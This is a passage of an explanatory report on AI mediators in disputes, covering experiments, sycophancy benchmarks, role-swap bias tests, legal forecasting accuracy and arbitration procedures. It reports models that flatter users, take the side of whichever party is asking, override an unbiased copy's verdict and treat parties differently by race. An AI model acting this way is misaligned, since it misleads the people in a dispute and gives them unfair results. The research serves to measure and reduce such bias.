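Researchers have tested modern systems with real groups, though mostly not with groups in a dispute. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) placed an AI facilitator in live conversations among three people, who discussed a policy, divided real money or chose a charity. They compared expert-written instructions with a rulebook that a model had developed by studying earlier conversations. With the rulebook, the AI took about 25% fewer turns and used 29% fewer words, and people reported less friction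 and felt more comfortable speaking. The two sets of groups took part in separate studies, so the rulebook may not explain all of the difference. People in these groups seem to have been happier when the AI wrote less, whereas the persuasion experiments found that an AI gains influence by writing a lot.

An AI that talks to one party in private can take sides without giving a verdict. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, had 38 students prepare for a dispute among roommates, 20 with an AI and 18 with professional mediators. Approval appeared in 36.6% of the AI's messages, compared with 18.9% of the professionals'. When a student did not want to dust or vacuum, the AI replied, "That's reasonable as a preference." Afterwards, students who had talked to the AI rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before, while those who had talked to a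 human rated them as less important.

The groups were small, and the roommates on the other side were fictional. But an AI that did this in private conversations with each party could leave both more convinced of their positions before they talked to each other. Bergen and Kraus reduced the approval to 16.8% by instructing the AI to challenge vague answers, raise the roommates' point of view and ask how likely the student's plan was to succeed. An AI may therefore need to do some reality testing just to stay neutral.

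An AI mediator that openly gives advice may seem less neutral. *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026) reports that students accepted an AI as fairly neutral while it organised their discussion and translated between their academic disciplines, but became less sure of its neutrality when it also advised them or challenged their views. The students were partly imagining how such an AI would behave, so this finding is more a prediction about trust than a measurement of it.

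*Mediating under the Shadow of AI* (Park, 2026) describes a web experiment with 1,000 people in South Korea that comes closest to testing AI involvement in the substance of a dispute. The experiment varied whether a chatbot conducted a court-linked mediation and whether an AI or a human drafted the proposed settlement. Participants initially distrusted the idea of AI mediation, but they rated the AI's proposals as fairer and more accurate than the human ones. An earlier abstract of the same research (ALSA, 2025) reports that neither use of AI significantly changed participants' willingness to accept the proposal or their satisfaction with the process.

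Park also found that explaining the general rules behind a proposal made people more likely to accept it when a chatbot was mediating. But when a human had written the proposal, explaining how those rules applied to the case made people less likely to accept it. The experiment compared proposals from a chatbot with proposals from a human, so it can't show how people would have reacted to a mediator who proposed nothing.

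### An experiment nobody has run

As of December 2026, no published trial appears to have given two real people in a dispute an AI mediator and varied whether it told them who had the better case. One registered study, *An experiment on algorithmic mediation*, uses mediation run by fixed rules, but it varies whether the participants' gender is visible.

The jersey dispute would be a good first case to test, with a person on each side and real money at stake. Both people would receive the same file of evidence, including the listing. A panel of judges would read the file in advance and decide what, if anything, the seller owed, much as a judge did for the motorcycle lawsuit that Babcock and colleagues used. The experiment would need several versions of the file, some favouring the buyer and some the seller.

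In every dispute, the AI would hear both accounts, then write an assessment of the merits and a recommended settlement. The experimenters would randomly choose whether the parties saw the assessment, the recommendation, both, or neither. Parties who did not see both would also receive a neutral summary to make up the difference in length, so that the amount of text could not explain the results.

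In experiments, the AI should write its assessment even when nobody will read it, so that researchers could compare people who read that their case was weak with people whose case the AI also judged weak but who never saw the assessment. This would finally test Kovach and Love's prediction about the party an opinion goes against. Hale and Gratch did something similar when they marked where the AI would have intervened in disputes that had no mediator.

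The researchers would count settlements and measure how far each one was from the panel's figure, since a mistaken forecast can also produce settlements. They would also record who walked out, ask each person separately how fair the process had been, and ask again three months later.

If about half of the pairs would settle without the assessment, detecting a rise to 60% takes roughly 385 pairs who see it and 385 who don't. The experiment can also test the recommendation with the same 770 pairs, because half of each group would see one. Paying all 1,540 people $6.50, the most that Hale and Gratch paid a seller, would cost about $10,000.

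People arguing over an imaginary jersey may not mind a verdict that would hurt if someone had really accused them of lying. A second trial should therefore use real disputes over small sums. An online marketplace that already handles thousands of refund claims could run it, provided both parties agreed to take part and could still use the ordinary complaints process afterwards.

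## Whether an AI can judge two parties accurately and without favour

An AI mediating between a contractor and a homeowner can misread their contract even if it treats them exactly alike, and it can favour whoever is typing even if it knows the law well. Favouritism is easier to test for than inaccuracy, because researchers don't need to know who is right to show that a model changes its answer depending on who is speaking.

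### Agreeing with whoever asks

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter the person it is talking to. It seems to come largely from training models on people's ratings of their answers, since people often prefer to hear that they are right. When one person asks for advice, a sycophantic model makes them overconfident in their case. When two people ask, its judgment shifts toward whichever of them it is talking to. In a dispute between a homeowner and a contractor over a delay, it might privately tell the contractor that the supplier was at fault, then tell the homeowner that a competent contractor would have ordered the cabinets earlier. Both would return to the talks thinking the mediator was on their side.

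ELEPHANT, a benchmark that the computer scientist Myra Cheng and colleagues released in 2025, tests whether a model favours whoever is telling the story. It uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether the writer was at fault. For posts where readers decided the writer was not at fault, the benchmark adds a second version told from the other person's side. The model reads the two versions separately and must answer, without explanation, whether the writer is at fault. Clearing both writers counts as moral sycophancy. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother describes a much-needed night out with coworkers.

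Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave four models 1,000 of these pairs in spring 2026. They used each model through both its ordinary chat app and its programming interface, which developers use to build their own products. The table shows the share of pairs in which the model cleared both writers.

| Model | Programming interface | Chat app |
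|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

The companies have since released stronger models, so these figures describe only the versions tested. Three of the four models were more sycophantic in the app than through the programming interface, but DeepSeek was less so, and a developer can't assume that either route is safer. Klem and Peters suspect that the apps' extra instructions to be warm and supportive made the three models more sycophantic, though their experiment couldn't confirm it. A company building a mediator would normally use the programming interface, but it would probably also tell the model to be warm.

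The measure probably exaggerates the problem. Finding neither writer at fault can be consistent, since a mother can be entitled to an evening out and her child entitled to be annoyed about dinner. The two versions also contain different details, and a model given only one has little else to go on, so it may side with each writer in turn, as a sensible friend might.

Tests that ask a single question may also understate how much a model comes to agree with a user over a long conversation. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tested 13 models in conversations with simulated users who held an opinion. Under direct questioning, the share of verdicts that matched the user's opinion rose from 22% to 71% as the conversation went on. Part of this rise probably came from models that declined to take a side at first, and a model with fixed opinions would match about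 half of the users by chance. Still, 71% is well above half, and a party who talks privately to an AI for an hour gives it many chances to adopt their view.

### Sixty disputes told from both sides

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) avoided the problem of differing details by always showing the model both accounts. They wrote 60 disputes over matters such as an overhanging tree, a loan, an inheritance and the custody of a child. Each has one set of facts and two paragraphs, one from each party's point of view. The prompt labelled one paragraph "my side of the story" and the other "their side of the story", and the model had to answer "You" or "Them".

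Christian and Mazor made four versions of each dispute, 240 prompts in total, by switching which party was "me" and which account came first. The wording of the two accounts stayed the same. A fair model would favour the same party in all four versions. Christian and Mazor also measured how strongly the model leaned, using log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. Log-odds of 0 mean that the model is undecided, and each increase of 2.3 multiplies the odds by ten.

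Making a party the user moved the log-odds in that party's favour by an average of 9.34 for GPT-4.1 and 16.10 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. If GPT-4.1 would otherwise be undecided between two people, A and B, a shift of 9.34 would put the log-odds of a verdict for A at +4.67 when A asks and −4.67 when B asks. The model would then favour whoever asked by about 107 to 1 (*e*^4.67). A's chance of winning would rise from under 1% to over 99% if A asked instead of B.

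Qwen leaned towards the user in all 60 disputes. GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority of them, which lowered its average lean towards the user but did not make it fairer. As Christian and Mazor point out, favouring one user does not help another whom the model has treated too harshly.

Christian and Mazor tried telling the models not to be sycophantic, to ignore which party was the user, or to answer as if they did not know which party it was, but none of these instructions removed the bias. Qwen's bias stayed above 11 with all of them. GPT-4.1's bias fell to between 2.5 and 6.6 with two of them, but the instruction not to be sycophantic moved it to −5.94, meaning the model favoured the other party. A developer who gave a mediator that instruction could bias it against the user, and would only find out by testing it.

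Letting the model consult a copy of itself that wasn't told who was asking worked much better. The copy was given the same two accounts under labels such as "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side", and Christian and Mazor then showed its answer to the original model. GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's answer 79% of the time, and its bias became much smaller. Some bias remained, because it accepted 83% of the answers that favoured the user and 76% of those that didn't. Christian and Mazor call this knowing sycophancy, since the model overruled an unbiased answer it had been given.

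A mediation service could use the copy's answer without letting the original model overrule it. The developer would have to set this up, because when Christian and Mazor let the models decide whether to consult a copy about a dispute, the models rarely did, and they often gave the copy too little information.

Neither model is now among the strongest. GPT-4.1 was close to the best available when Christian and Mazor chose it, and Qwen2.5-7B is small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Newer models may be much less biased, although Klem and Peters's results suggest that the bias had not disappeared by spring 2026.

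Sycophancy seems to matter less when nobody in the dispute is the user. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) had 20 versions of various models judge 15 appeal cases on which the real judges had disagreed. In one test, a model decided a case from the facts alone and then read an argument for the opposite side. One version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 departed from its original decision 55% of the time when the argument came as a user's reply, but only 11% of the time when the same argument came in a fresh conversation. Suttle and Lillis conclude that two opposing advocates largely neutralise this kind of sycophancy, because there is no single user to agree with.

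Christian and Mazor's models were also given both sides and still favoured the user, so including both accounts is not enough to make a model impartial. The model must also not treat either party as the person it is working for. In a shared thread the contractor and the homeowner are both users, but the AI might favour whoever opened the thread, pays for the service or wrote last. Neither experiment tested this.

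### A role-swap test for the kitchen

Christian and Mazor's design can become a test of an AI mediator, which this example calls a role-swap test. The developer takes the contractor's and the homeowner's full accounts and asks the AI what a court would award the contractor. In two versions of the prompt the contractor is "me", and in the other two the homeowner is. The order of the accounts also changes. The answers might look like this:

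| | Contractor's account first | Homeowner's account first |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor is "me" | $8,200 | $7,800 |
| The homeowner is "me" | $6,400 | $6,000 |

The average forecast is $8,000 when the contractor asks and $6,200 when the homeowner asks, a difference of $1,800. Putting the contractor's account first adds another $400. The developer should also run a version that calls the two parties Person D and Person Q. If that version gives $7,000, the AI is adding $1,000 when the contractor asks and subtracting $800 when the homeowner asks.

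Models don't always give the same answer twice, so the developer needs to run each version several times. When Suttle and Lillis repeated a case without any arguments, the models gave their most common answer between 71% and 97% of the time. For almost every model, changing which party went first had a larger effect than this variation. It changed the winner in 11% to 18% of trials for the large commercial models, and in 58% for one very small model. A mediator that gives the same verdict regardless of who is asking could therefore still change it when the parties swap order.

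To test a shared thread, the developer would vary who opened the conversation, who wrote last and who invited the AI. The developer can also vary how well each party writes. Rewriting the homeowner's account in fluent English without adding facts should not change the forecast.

The test should leave out swaps that change the right answer. The law may give a customer rights that a contractor lacks, such as the double deduction for an ignored complaint, so an AI that treated the two identically would be wrong. The quarrel over housework allows a fuller swap, because the developer can make either person the one who does 20 hours a week. The AI should find the division equally unfair either way.

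The developer has to check the AI's bias in each dispute, because an AI can have a good average and still fail. If it favours the user by $2,000 in one kitchen dispute and the other party by $2,000 in the next, its average bias is zero, but it has judged both disputes wrongly.

### Race and gender

Christian and Mazor also tested whether the two models changed their decisions according to someone's race or gender. They gave the models 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion, and compared the answers with those the models gave when the prompt left out race and gender. Adding these details moved the log-odds of a yes by an average of 1.34 for Qwen and 3.85 for GPT-4.1, sometimes up and sometimes down. Both models also systematically favoured some groups over others.

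Instructions to ignore race and gender narrowed the differences between groups, but both models still favoured Black people. They also moved individual answers further from those the models gave when this information was withheld. For GPT-4.1, this gap averaged 3.85 without the instructions, 4.85 when Christian and Mazor told it not to discriminate, and 9.24 when they told it to answer as if it did not know the information. When the models could see the answer of a copy that had not been given race or gender, they no longer significantly favoured any group.

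These decisions each concerned one person, so they are only indirect evidence about disputes. The bias ran the opposite way from the settlements in Albuquerque, where minority claimants received less. An AI that favoured minority claimants would not make up for what those mediators did, and would be unfair to the other party. Klem and Peters cite research in which models were especially sycophantic towards simulated Hispanic users, so how much a model flatters someone may also depend on who that person appears to be.

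Hiding who the parties are takes more than removing their names. When GPT-4.1 wrote its own blinded prompts, it left "he" or "she" in up to a third of them. A homeowner who writes in a second language also remains recognisable without a name. An AI could rewrite both accounts in the same plain style before a copy of it judges them, but it might lose or distort a detail, so both parties should check the result.

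An AI can't judge a complaint of racial discrimination at work without knowing the race of the people involved. Christian and Mazor accept that knowing such facts can make a decision fairer.

### What flattering advice does to a conflict

Sycophancy affects a dispute even when the AI is advising only one person. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 804 people to imagine being the person in a quarrel whom human readers had judged to be in the wrong. Some read an AI response that approved of what they had done, and the others read one that didn't. In a second experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own for eight rounds with an AI that the researchers had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic.

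Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. People who read the approving response rated themselves 2.04 points higher on being right and 1.45 points lower on willingness to repair the relationship. The differences were smaller in the live conversations, at 1.04 and 0.49 points. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in the version published in *Science*, which covers three experiments with 2,405 people.

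Everyone in these two experiments got advice from one of the two AIs, so the results can't show how people would have felt without any. The sycophantic AI may have made people more stubborn, or the other AI may have persuaded them that they were partly to blame. Either way, an AI's view of who was right changed how people saw their own conflict, which matters for a mediator. The experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised.

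The sycophantic AI mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may explain some of its effect. An AI talking privately to the homeowner could counter this by asking how the delay looked to the contractor, much as Bergen and Kraus instructed their AI to do with the roommates.

People nevertheless rated the sycophantic AI's responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that asked each party to rate a private conversation with its AI mediator would therefore reward flattery.

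Family lawyers and others who deal with litigants say they already see the results. *AI används för att ge råd i skilsmässor* (Stenlund, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report in which American family lawyers complain that clients' AI-written documents and mistaken legal arguments create extra work and push up costs. *Family law AI tools “could make conflict worse”* (Hilborne, 2026) reports that Natalie Byrom, a former adviser to the courts in England and Wales, has warned that sycophantic tools could turn "good-faith litigants into intransigent ones". Byrom also fears that the tools will encourage domestic abusers and help them produce convincing court documents.

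Bassett (2026), in *Why advisers must warn divorcing clients about AI-generated assumptions*, urges lawyers to challenge what clients have learned from AI, because family law seldom gives clear-cut answers. The lawyers in Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks* say AI gives clients unrealistic expectations and irrelevant or inaccurate case law, and makes them doubt their lawyers. The Family Mediation Council has also warned separating couples against relying on AI for decisions about divorce (Family Law, *Family Mediation Council warns separating couples against relying on AI*).

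None of these warnings includes figures on how often the problem occurs. Lawyers mostly meet the people whom AI did not help, since a couple who settled after a sensible answer from a chatbot had less reason to hire a lawyer. Lawyers also lose business when people get advice elsewhere. Clients were overconfident long before chatbots existed. Byrom's warning about stubborn litigants seems to rest on experiments like Cheng's, so it adds little independent evidence.

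The warnings are still plausible, and the settlement-zone calculation shows how little flattery it takes to prevent a settlement. Suppose a court would award the contractor $7,000 and a hearing would cost each party $1,500. If both knew this, they could settle anywhere between $5,500 and $8,500. But the contractor's chatbot predicts $8,500, which is $1,500 too high, and the homeowner's predicts $5,000, which is $2,000 too low. The contractor will now accept no less than $7,000 and the homeowner will pay no more than $6,500, so they go to court.

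A mediating AI could ask each party to try the role-swap test themselves. The homeowner would give the same chatbot the same accounts, this time posing as the contractor. If the chatbot then said the contractor was right, the homeowner would have reason to trust its earlier answer less.

### How well models forecast and decide cases

A model that favours neither party still has to get the law and the likely result right. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) measured how predictable the outcomes of ordinary lawsuits are from the court record. The study used 102,721 civil cases from 12 American states. A language model extracted information from each document, and a statistical model used that information and the results of similar earlier cases to estimate whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle.

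On later cases outside its training data, the system predicted the right outcome for 61% of documents. Always guessing "settlement" would have been right for 45%. When the system estimated the chance of a win or a loss at above 90%, it was right at least 95% of the time, but only about one document in twenty received such an estimate. When its estimates were in the middle range, it was right about half the time.

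An AI that gave forecasts only when it was this confident would rarely mislead anyone, but it would give none in most disputes. The kitchen case might be easier to forecast than average, because lawsuits in state courts and those involving individuals were more predictable. More documents might not help, because among cases of the same length, forecasts did not become more certain as the record grew.

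The system also has "settlement" as one of its three possible answers, whereas the contractor and the homeowner want to know what will happen if they don't settle. It predicts who wins but not how much, so a judgment for $7,000 and a judgment for $1,000 would both count as wins for the contractor.

*Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested how well GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 could forecast the decisions in every case argued before the United States Supreme Court in the term that began in October 2025. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but the usual measures of performance made them look better than they were. Supreme Court cases also depend far more on disputed law than on facts such as the condition of someone's kitchen doors.

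Deciding a case correctly is different from predicting how a judge will decide it. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an experiment that researchers had run with professional judges. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy for a party did not, while the reverse was true of the judges. Changing the model's instructions did not make it decide more like a judge. If real judges respond to sympathy, an AI that reasons only from the rules could state the law well and still predict the ruling badly. An AI mediator should therefore tell the parties whether it is predicting a court's decision or giving its own reading of the law.

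Civil disputes seem to be harder for models than criminal cases. *ChJGBench* (2026) had models write judgments for Chinese cases, and they generally scored lower on the civil ones. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the best average, ahead of smaller models with special legal training, so a model sold as a legal one isn't necessarily a better judge of contracts.

The parties' skill also affects the result. In Suttle and Lillis's main experiment, two AI advocates of different ability argued each appeal, and the researchers chose at random which side each took. If only the merits had mattered, each advocate would have won half the time. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 66% and 79% of the time with the large commercial models as judges, and over 90% with the most easily swayed model.

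A judge should be open to good arguments, so some of this effect is desirable. Suttle and Lillis deliberately chose cases on which competent judges had disagreed, and the effect might be much smaller in clear cases. But the experiment suggests that the contractor's better writing could influence the AI's forecast.

### When the AI has only two accounts

These tests mostly give the model a statement of facts or a court record. In Christian and Mazor's disputes, too, both accounts describe the same events and differ over who was being reasonable. But the contractor and the homeowner disagree about what happened with the cabinets, and a model can't determine that by reasoning further about their two accounts.

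Probability theory shows why. The odds that the contractor is honest, after the AI has read their account, should be

odds before reading × (chance that an honest contractor would write this ÷ chance that a lying one would)

If honest and lying contractors are equally likely to blame the supplier, the AI can't learn from that account whether this contractor is lying. Its opinion would rest only on what it already believed about contractors. If it announced that the contractor "probably lied", it would be presenting a stereotype as a finding about this person.

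Evidence is more useful when a liar would struggle to produce it. Suppose 80% of honest contractors could show an email from the supplier about the delay, but only 5% of lying ones could. An honest contractor is then 16 times as likely to be able to show the email. If the contractor shows it, an AI that started with even odds should put the chance that the contractor is honest at 16 in 17, or about 94%. These percentages are invented, but they show why asking for the email helps more than comparing how sincere the two accounts sound.

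Disputed facts also change what a forecast means. If the contractor says the repairs would cost $1,000 and the homeowner says $5,000, a court might award $9,000 or $5,000. Giving both figures and explaining that they depend on the cost of the repairs would be more honest than forecasting the $7,000 average, which would only reflect the AI's uncertainty about whom to believe. An independent builder's inspection could remove most of the $4,000 difference.

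An AI can predict that the homeowner will lose in court even if it doesn't believe the contractor, because the homeowner would have to prove that the contractor lied. The AI needs to make this clear, because a homeowner who reads "You probably can't prove it" may think the AI has decided that the contractor didn't lie.

### Why a fair model can still be wrong

Suppose another AI takes the role-swap test and forecasts $4,000 in all four versions, when a court would award $7,000. It passes, but its forecast is $3,000 too low. The AI in the earlier table failed by $1,800, yet its average forecast of $7,100 was only $100 too high.

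The test can't detect a mistake that affects every version equally. If the AI reads the estimated completion date as a fixed promise, it will do so whoever asks. An AI that underrates all contractors will underrate this one in all four versions, and one that always awards half the bill will pass every time. Christian and Mazor's study had the same limitation. They measured how far each answer was from the blinded copy's, which was the right comparison for detecting favouritism, but they did not check whether the copy had chosen the party with the better case.

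To measure accuracy, a developer needs disputes with known results. Court judgments provide some, but the cases that reach judgment are not typical. Lera and colleagues found that settlement was most common among moderately predictable cases, so very clear and very uncertain cases are overrepresented among those that courts decide. The developer could cover the missing cases by asking experienced judges to decide a sample of settled disputes without seeing the AI's forecasts.

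That would work for what the homeowner owes, but not for whether the contractor should have phoned about the delay, because there a panel could only add its own opinions to the AI's.

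## Ways to give an evaluation: consent, timing and separate roles

An AI that forecasts well and passes a role-swap test can still spoil a mediation by giving its opinion to people who don't want it, or before they have finished explaining the dispute. To prevent this, mediators and courts use several procedures, which differ in who hears the opinion, when, and what a party gives up by rejecting it.

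| Procedure | Who hears the opinion | When | What a party loses by rejecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion on request | Both parties, at the same time | After both have given their accounts and agreed to hear it | No legal right, but the other party has heard it too |
| Mediator's proposal | Both parties receive the same terms, and only the mediator sees their answers | When offers have stalled | The chance to settle on those terms |
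| Early neutral evaluation | Both parties, from someone other than the mediator | Before they have spent much on a lawsuit | No legal right, but they have paid for the opinion |
| Mediation followed by arbitration | Both parties, as a binding award | After mediation has failed | They can't reject the award |

### An opinion only when both ask

Under this rule, the AI gives no view on the merits unless the contractor and the homeowner both want one. If it asks them in the shared thread, a homeowner who says no will look afraid of the answer, so the AI should ask each of them privately. Even then, a contractor who said yes and hears nothing can work out that the homeowner said no. Asking at the start also helps, because refusing then reveals less about how a party thinks the talks are going.

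Both parties may agree to an evaluation only because each expects it to support them. In the earlier deadlock, both expected to win in court, so each would expect the same from a neutral opinion. Before they choose, the AI should warn them that at least one will probably be disappointed. It should also explain whether it would predict an award or recommend terms, what evidence it would use and what could make it wrong.

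One party's refusal to hear an opinion shouldn't stop the AI from giving general legal information or correcting a false statement of fact. Otherwise the contractor could, by refusing, keep the homeowner from learning about the double deduction for an ignored complaint.

If the two people disagree about whether they want an opinion on the merits, the AI should not give one, because it can still do so later, but they can't forget an opinion once they have read it. One person's refusal offers limited protection, though, since the other can ask a different chatbot, which will get only one account. The AI can mention this to both of them before they choose, but repeating it to the one who refused would pressure that person.

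### A mediator's proposal

In a mediator's proposal, like those Klerman made in employment disputes, the mediator gives both parties the same terms and a deadline, and each answers in private. If either says no, the mediator tells them only that there is no deal.

If the homeowner accepts $7,000 and the contractor refuses, the homeowner's answer stays private, so the contractor can't treat $7,000 as the homeowner's new starting offer. That makes it fairly safe to say yes, which is the procedure's main attraction for people who are afraid to make the next concession.

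However, the AI learns both answers and can easily misuse them. If the contractor refuses and the AI then proposes $7,400, the contractor will see that refusing leads to a higher proposal, and the homeowner's private acceptance will have raised the price. One way to avoid this is to tell both parties in advance that there will be only one proposal.

The AI also has to explain what the figure means. A sum that two people might accept is not necessarily what a court would award, but someone given a precise number by an AI may think it is. *MedAIting with the Mediators* (Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 21 professional mediators. One of them, called Lina in the paper, described a case in which the parties became attached to a settlement figure an AI had suggested, and the talks stalled. A confidential answer protects a party's bargaining position, but whoever has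 seen the figure will still remember it.

### Early neutral evaluation

In early neutral evaluation, an outsider, usually a lawyer who knows the subject, hears a short version of both cases soon after a lawsuit begins. The evaluator then tells the parties how strong each case looks. Nobody has to accept the opinion, and a mediator can help the parties decide what to do with it.

Having someone other than the mediator give the evaluation meets one of Kovach and Love's main objections, because a party who dislikes the opinion can be angry with the evaluator and still trust the mediator. The homeowner could tell the mediator, "That lawyer barely looked at the doors," and the mediator would have no opinion to defend. Wissler reports that lawyers reacted favourably to recommendations, suggestions and opinions especially in early neutral evaluation. But in the Ohio courts, lawyers disliked recommendations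 less than their clients did, so their reactions are weak evidence of how two people without lawyers would react.

An early opinion can save the parties most of the cost of a lawsuit, but the evaluator has less evidence. In the kitchen dispute, a sensible time to give one would be after an independent builder has inspected the doors and before either party has paid a lawyer to prepare for a hearing.

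A human evaluator adds a second fee, which may be hard to justify in a $10,000 dispute. A second copy of the AI would cost very little. It could read the documents and both accounts, but not the private conversations, and send both parties the same opinion. However, the parties may not see much difference between two copies of one model. If the copy tells the contractor that the claim is weak, the contractor may well blame the AI mediator, which is the same product and would probably have written much the same opinion.

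### Mediation followed by arbitration

The parties can also agree in advance to med-arb, in which an arbitrator decides the dispute if mediation fails. The arbitrator can be the mediator or someone who took no part in the mediation.

McGillicuddy, Welton and Pruitt (1987), in *Third-Party Intervention*, tested both versions in a field experiment at a community mediation centre. They randomly assigned disputants and mediators to one of three arrangements, which differed in what happened if there was no agreement. In ordinary mediation, the hearing ended. In the second arrangement, the mediator became the arbitrator. In the third, someone who had not been at the mediation arbitrated.

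Disputants whose mediator might later judge them did more problem-solving, and were less hostile and competitive, than those in ordinary mediation. Disputants who faced a different arbitrator fell in between. Mediators who would hand over to that arbitrator were less involved throughout the session than mediators in the other two groups.

Because the assignments were random, this is better evidence of cause and effect than most research on mediators' techniques. McGillicuddy and colleagues explain the results by the motives that each arrangement creates, and two seem likely. People who face binding arbitration risk losing control of the outcome, so they have a reason to settle now. If the mediator will also be the arbitrator, they also have a reason to look reasonable in mediation. That would explain why the effect was weaker when the arbitrator was someone else.

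People may make reasonable offers partly to impress a mediator who could later decide the dispute. This can still be useful, since the other side may accept those offers. But the parties may also give way because they are afraid. Bowles, in a working paper for the Center for Public Leadership, cites this experiment and later research as evidence that mediators who can impose an outcome sometimes use heavy-handed tactics to get an agreement. If such a mediator tells the contractor, "I'd take the $6,000," the contractor has to wonder whether refusing will lead to a lower award.

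### Why parties hide things from a future judge

In ordinary mediation, the contractor might privately tell the AI that they ordered the cabinets two weeks late, or that they would accept $6,500. The AI could use the admission to suggest an apology, and the figure to see whether a deal is possible. If the AI may later decide the case, the contractor has good reason to withhold both. An arbitrator who knows that the contractor would accept $6,500 might find it hard to award $8,000.

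Private meetings also let one party influence the judge without giving the other a chance to respond. The contractor could tell the AI in confidence that the homeowner had admitted to damaging a door. The AI could then reduce the deduction for repairs without the homeowner ever hearing the accusation. Private meetings could therefore leave the AI with untested claims as well as incomplete information.

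A second AI instance without access to the private conversations would solve part of this problem, because it would never have received a confession that a human mediator couldn't reliably ignore. The developer would also have to withhold any offers and concessions made in the shared thread. It is safest to have both parties write new submissions for the second instance and to forbid them from quoting the mediation.

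The parties would still have to trust the company to keep the two instances apart. The contractor can't inspect the company's servers and may stay guarded if it stores both sets of conversations. An outside auditor could check the separation, and the company could delete the private conversations before arbitration begins.

Using the same model to mediate and then arbitrate creates another problem. Suppose the mediating instance predicts an award of $7,000, and arbitration would cost each party $500. If a copy will decide the case, the parties almost know the award in advance. The contractor won't accept less than $6,500 and the homeowner won't pay more than $7,500, so they will probably settle within $500 of the model's figure, even if the model has misread the contract. Rejecting the forecast and going to arbitration wouldn't protect either of them, because the copy is likely to make the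 same mistake. A human arbitrator, or a model from another developer, would give them a better chance of a fresh judgment.

Arbitration can also come before mediation. An arbitrator decides the case from written submissions and seals the award. A mediator then helps the parties negotiate, and they open the award only if the talks fail. Nothing a party admits in mediation can change the award, because it is already written. This would suit an AI, because one instance could write the award cheaply and another could mediate without seeing it. But the award would not account for facts that emerge during the talks, such as an email from a supplier.

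### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association, which provides arbitrators and mediators, offers a service in which everyone knows from the start that an AI will help decide the case. When the service launched in November 2025, it was limited to construction disputes with two parties and no live hearing (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). It now takes commercial cases as well.

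The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) require both parties to consent to the AI making a preliminary decision. If either party prefers ordinary arbitration, the association uses its usual procedure, as long as their contract calls for arbitration with it. The claimant pays $2,500, and both sides then take turns submitting arguments and evidence.

The AI summarises each side's claims, evidence and legal authorities, and the parties can correct the summaries. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) says that people often feel a judge or arbitrator has not understood their case, and that this step helps to check whether the AI has. The AI then drafts an award with brief reasons. A human arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft and issues the final award.

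The service avoids the main problem with an evaluative mediator because nobody who signs up for arbitration will mistake the result for help with their own negotiation. The AI and the human arbitrator consider only what the parties submit. The parties can pause the case for up to 30 days to try mediation, so the two procedures can stay separate.

The service is less open about how it reaches a decision. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the parties never see the AI's analysis of the key issues or its draft award. They therefore can't tell whether the human arbitrator rethought the whole case or approved the draft in ten minutes. The difference can matter legally. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian decision set aside an arbitral award for relying too heavily on AI, and raises the question of how anyone would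 detect such reliance when the award contains no obvious errors.

Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the service had not issued an award as of March 2026. The association now advertises savings of 35% to 45% in cost and 20% to 25% in time, but those figures must come from a short record, and they don't show whether the awards were right.

The rules also allow the parties to choose an advisory award at the start, which neither can use as evidence in court or another arbitration. For the contractor and the homeowner, this would amount to a neutral evaluation by someone other than their mediator. But the fee is a quarter of the disputed bill, and the submissions could take about eight weeks if both sides used all the time the rules allow. They would probably learn more about the doors, for less money, from an hour with an independent builder.

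### A proposal for Canadian family courts

National Magazine's 2026 proposal, *The case for court-hosted AI family mediation in Canada*, would make evaluation a routine part of divorce. Canada's civil courts had more than 278,500 active family cases in the previous year, and by some counts as many as 80% of the people in them had no lawyer. In response, the proposal calls for a free, court-run AI mediation service that most separating couples would have to try before a judge heard their case.

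Each spouse would first complete a sworn statement alone, including questions about safety. The AI would record what they agree on. For each remaining issue, it would state the law and the result a court could realistically reach, and show both spouses the same figure. It could suggest options based on similar cases and would draft any agreement they reached. Either spouse could have a lawyer review every proposal. A human supervisor would watch for trouble, and the mediation would stop if anyone raised a safety concern.

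The AI would draw its answers from a closed collection of statutes, guidelines and decisions, and cite a source for every claim. That should prevent it from inventing cases, but it could still misapply a real one. The citations would at least let a spouse or their lawyer check its claims.

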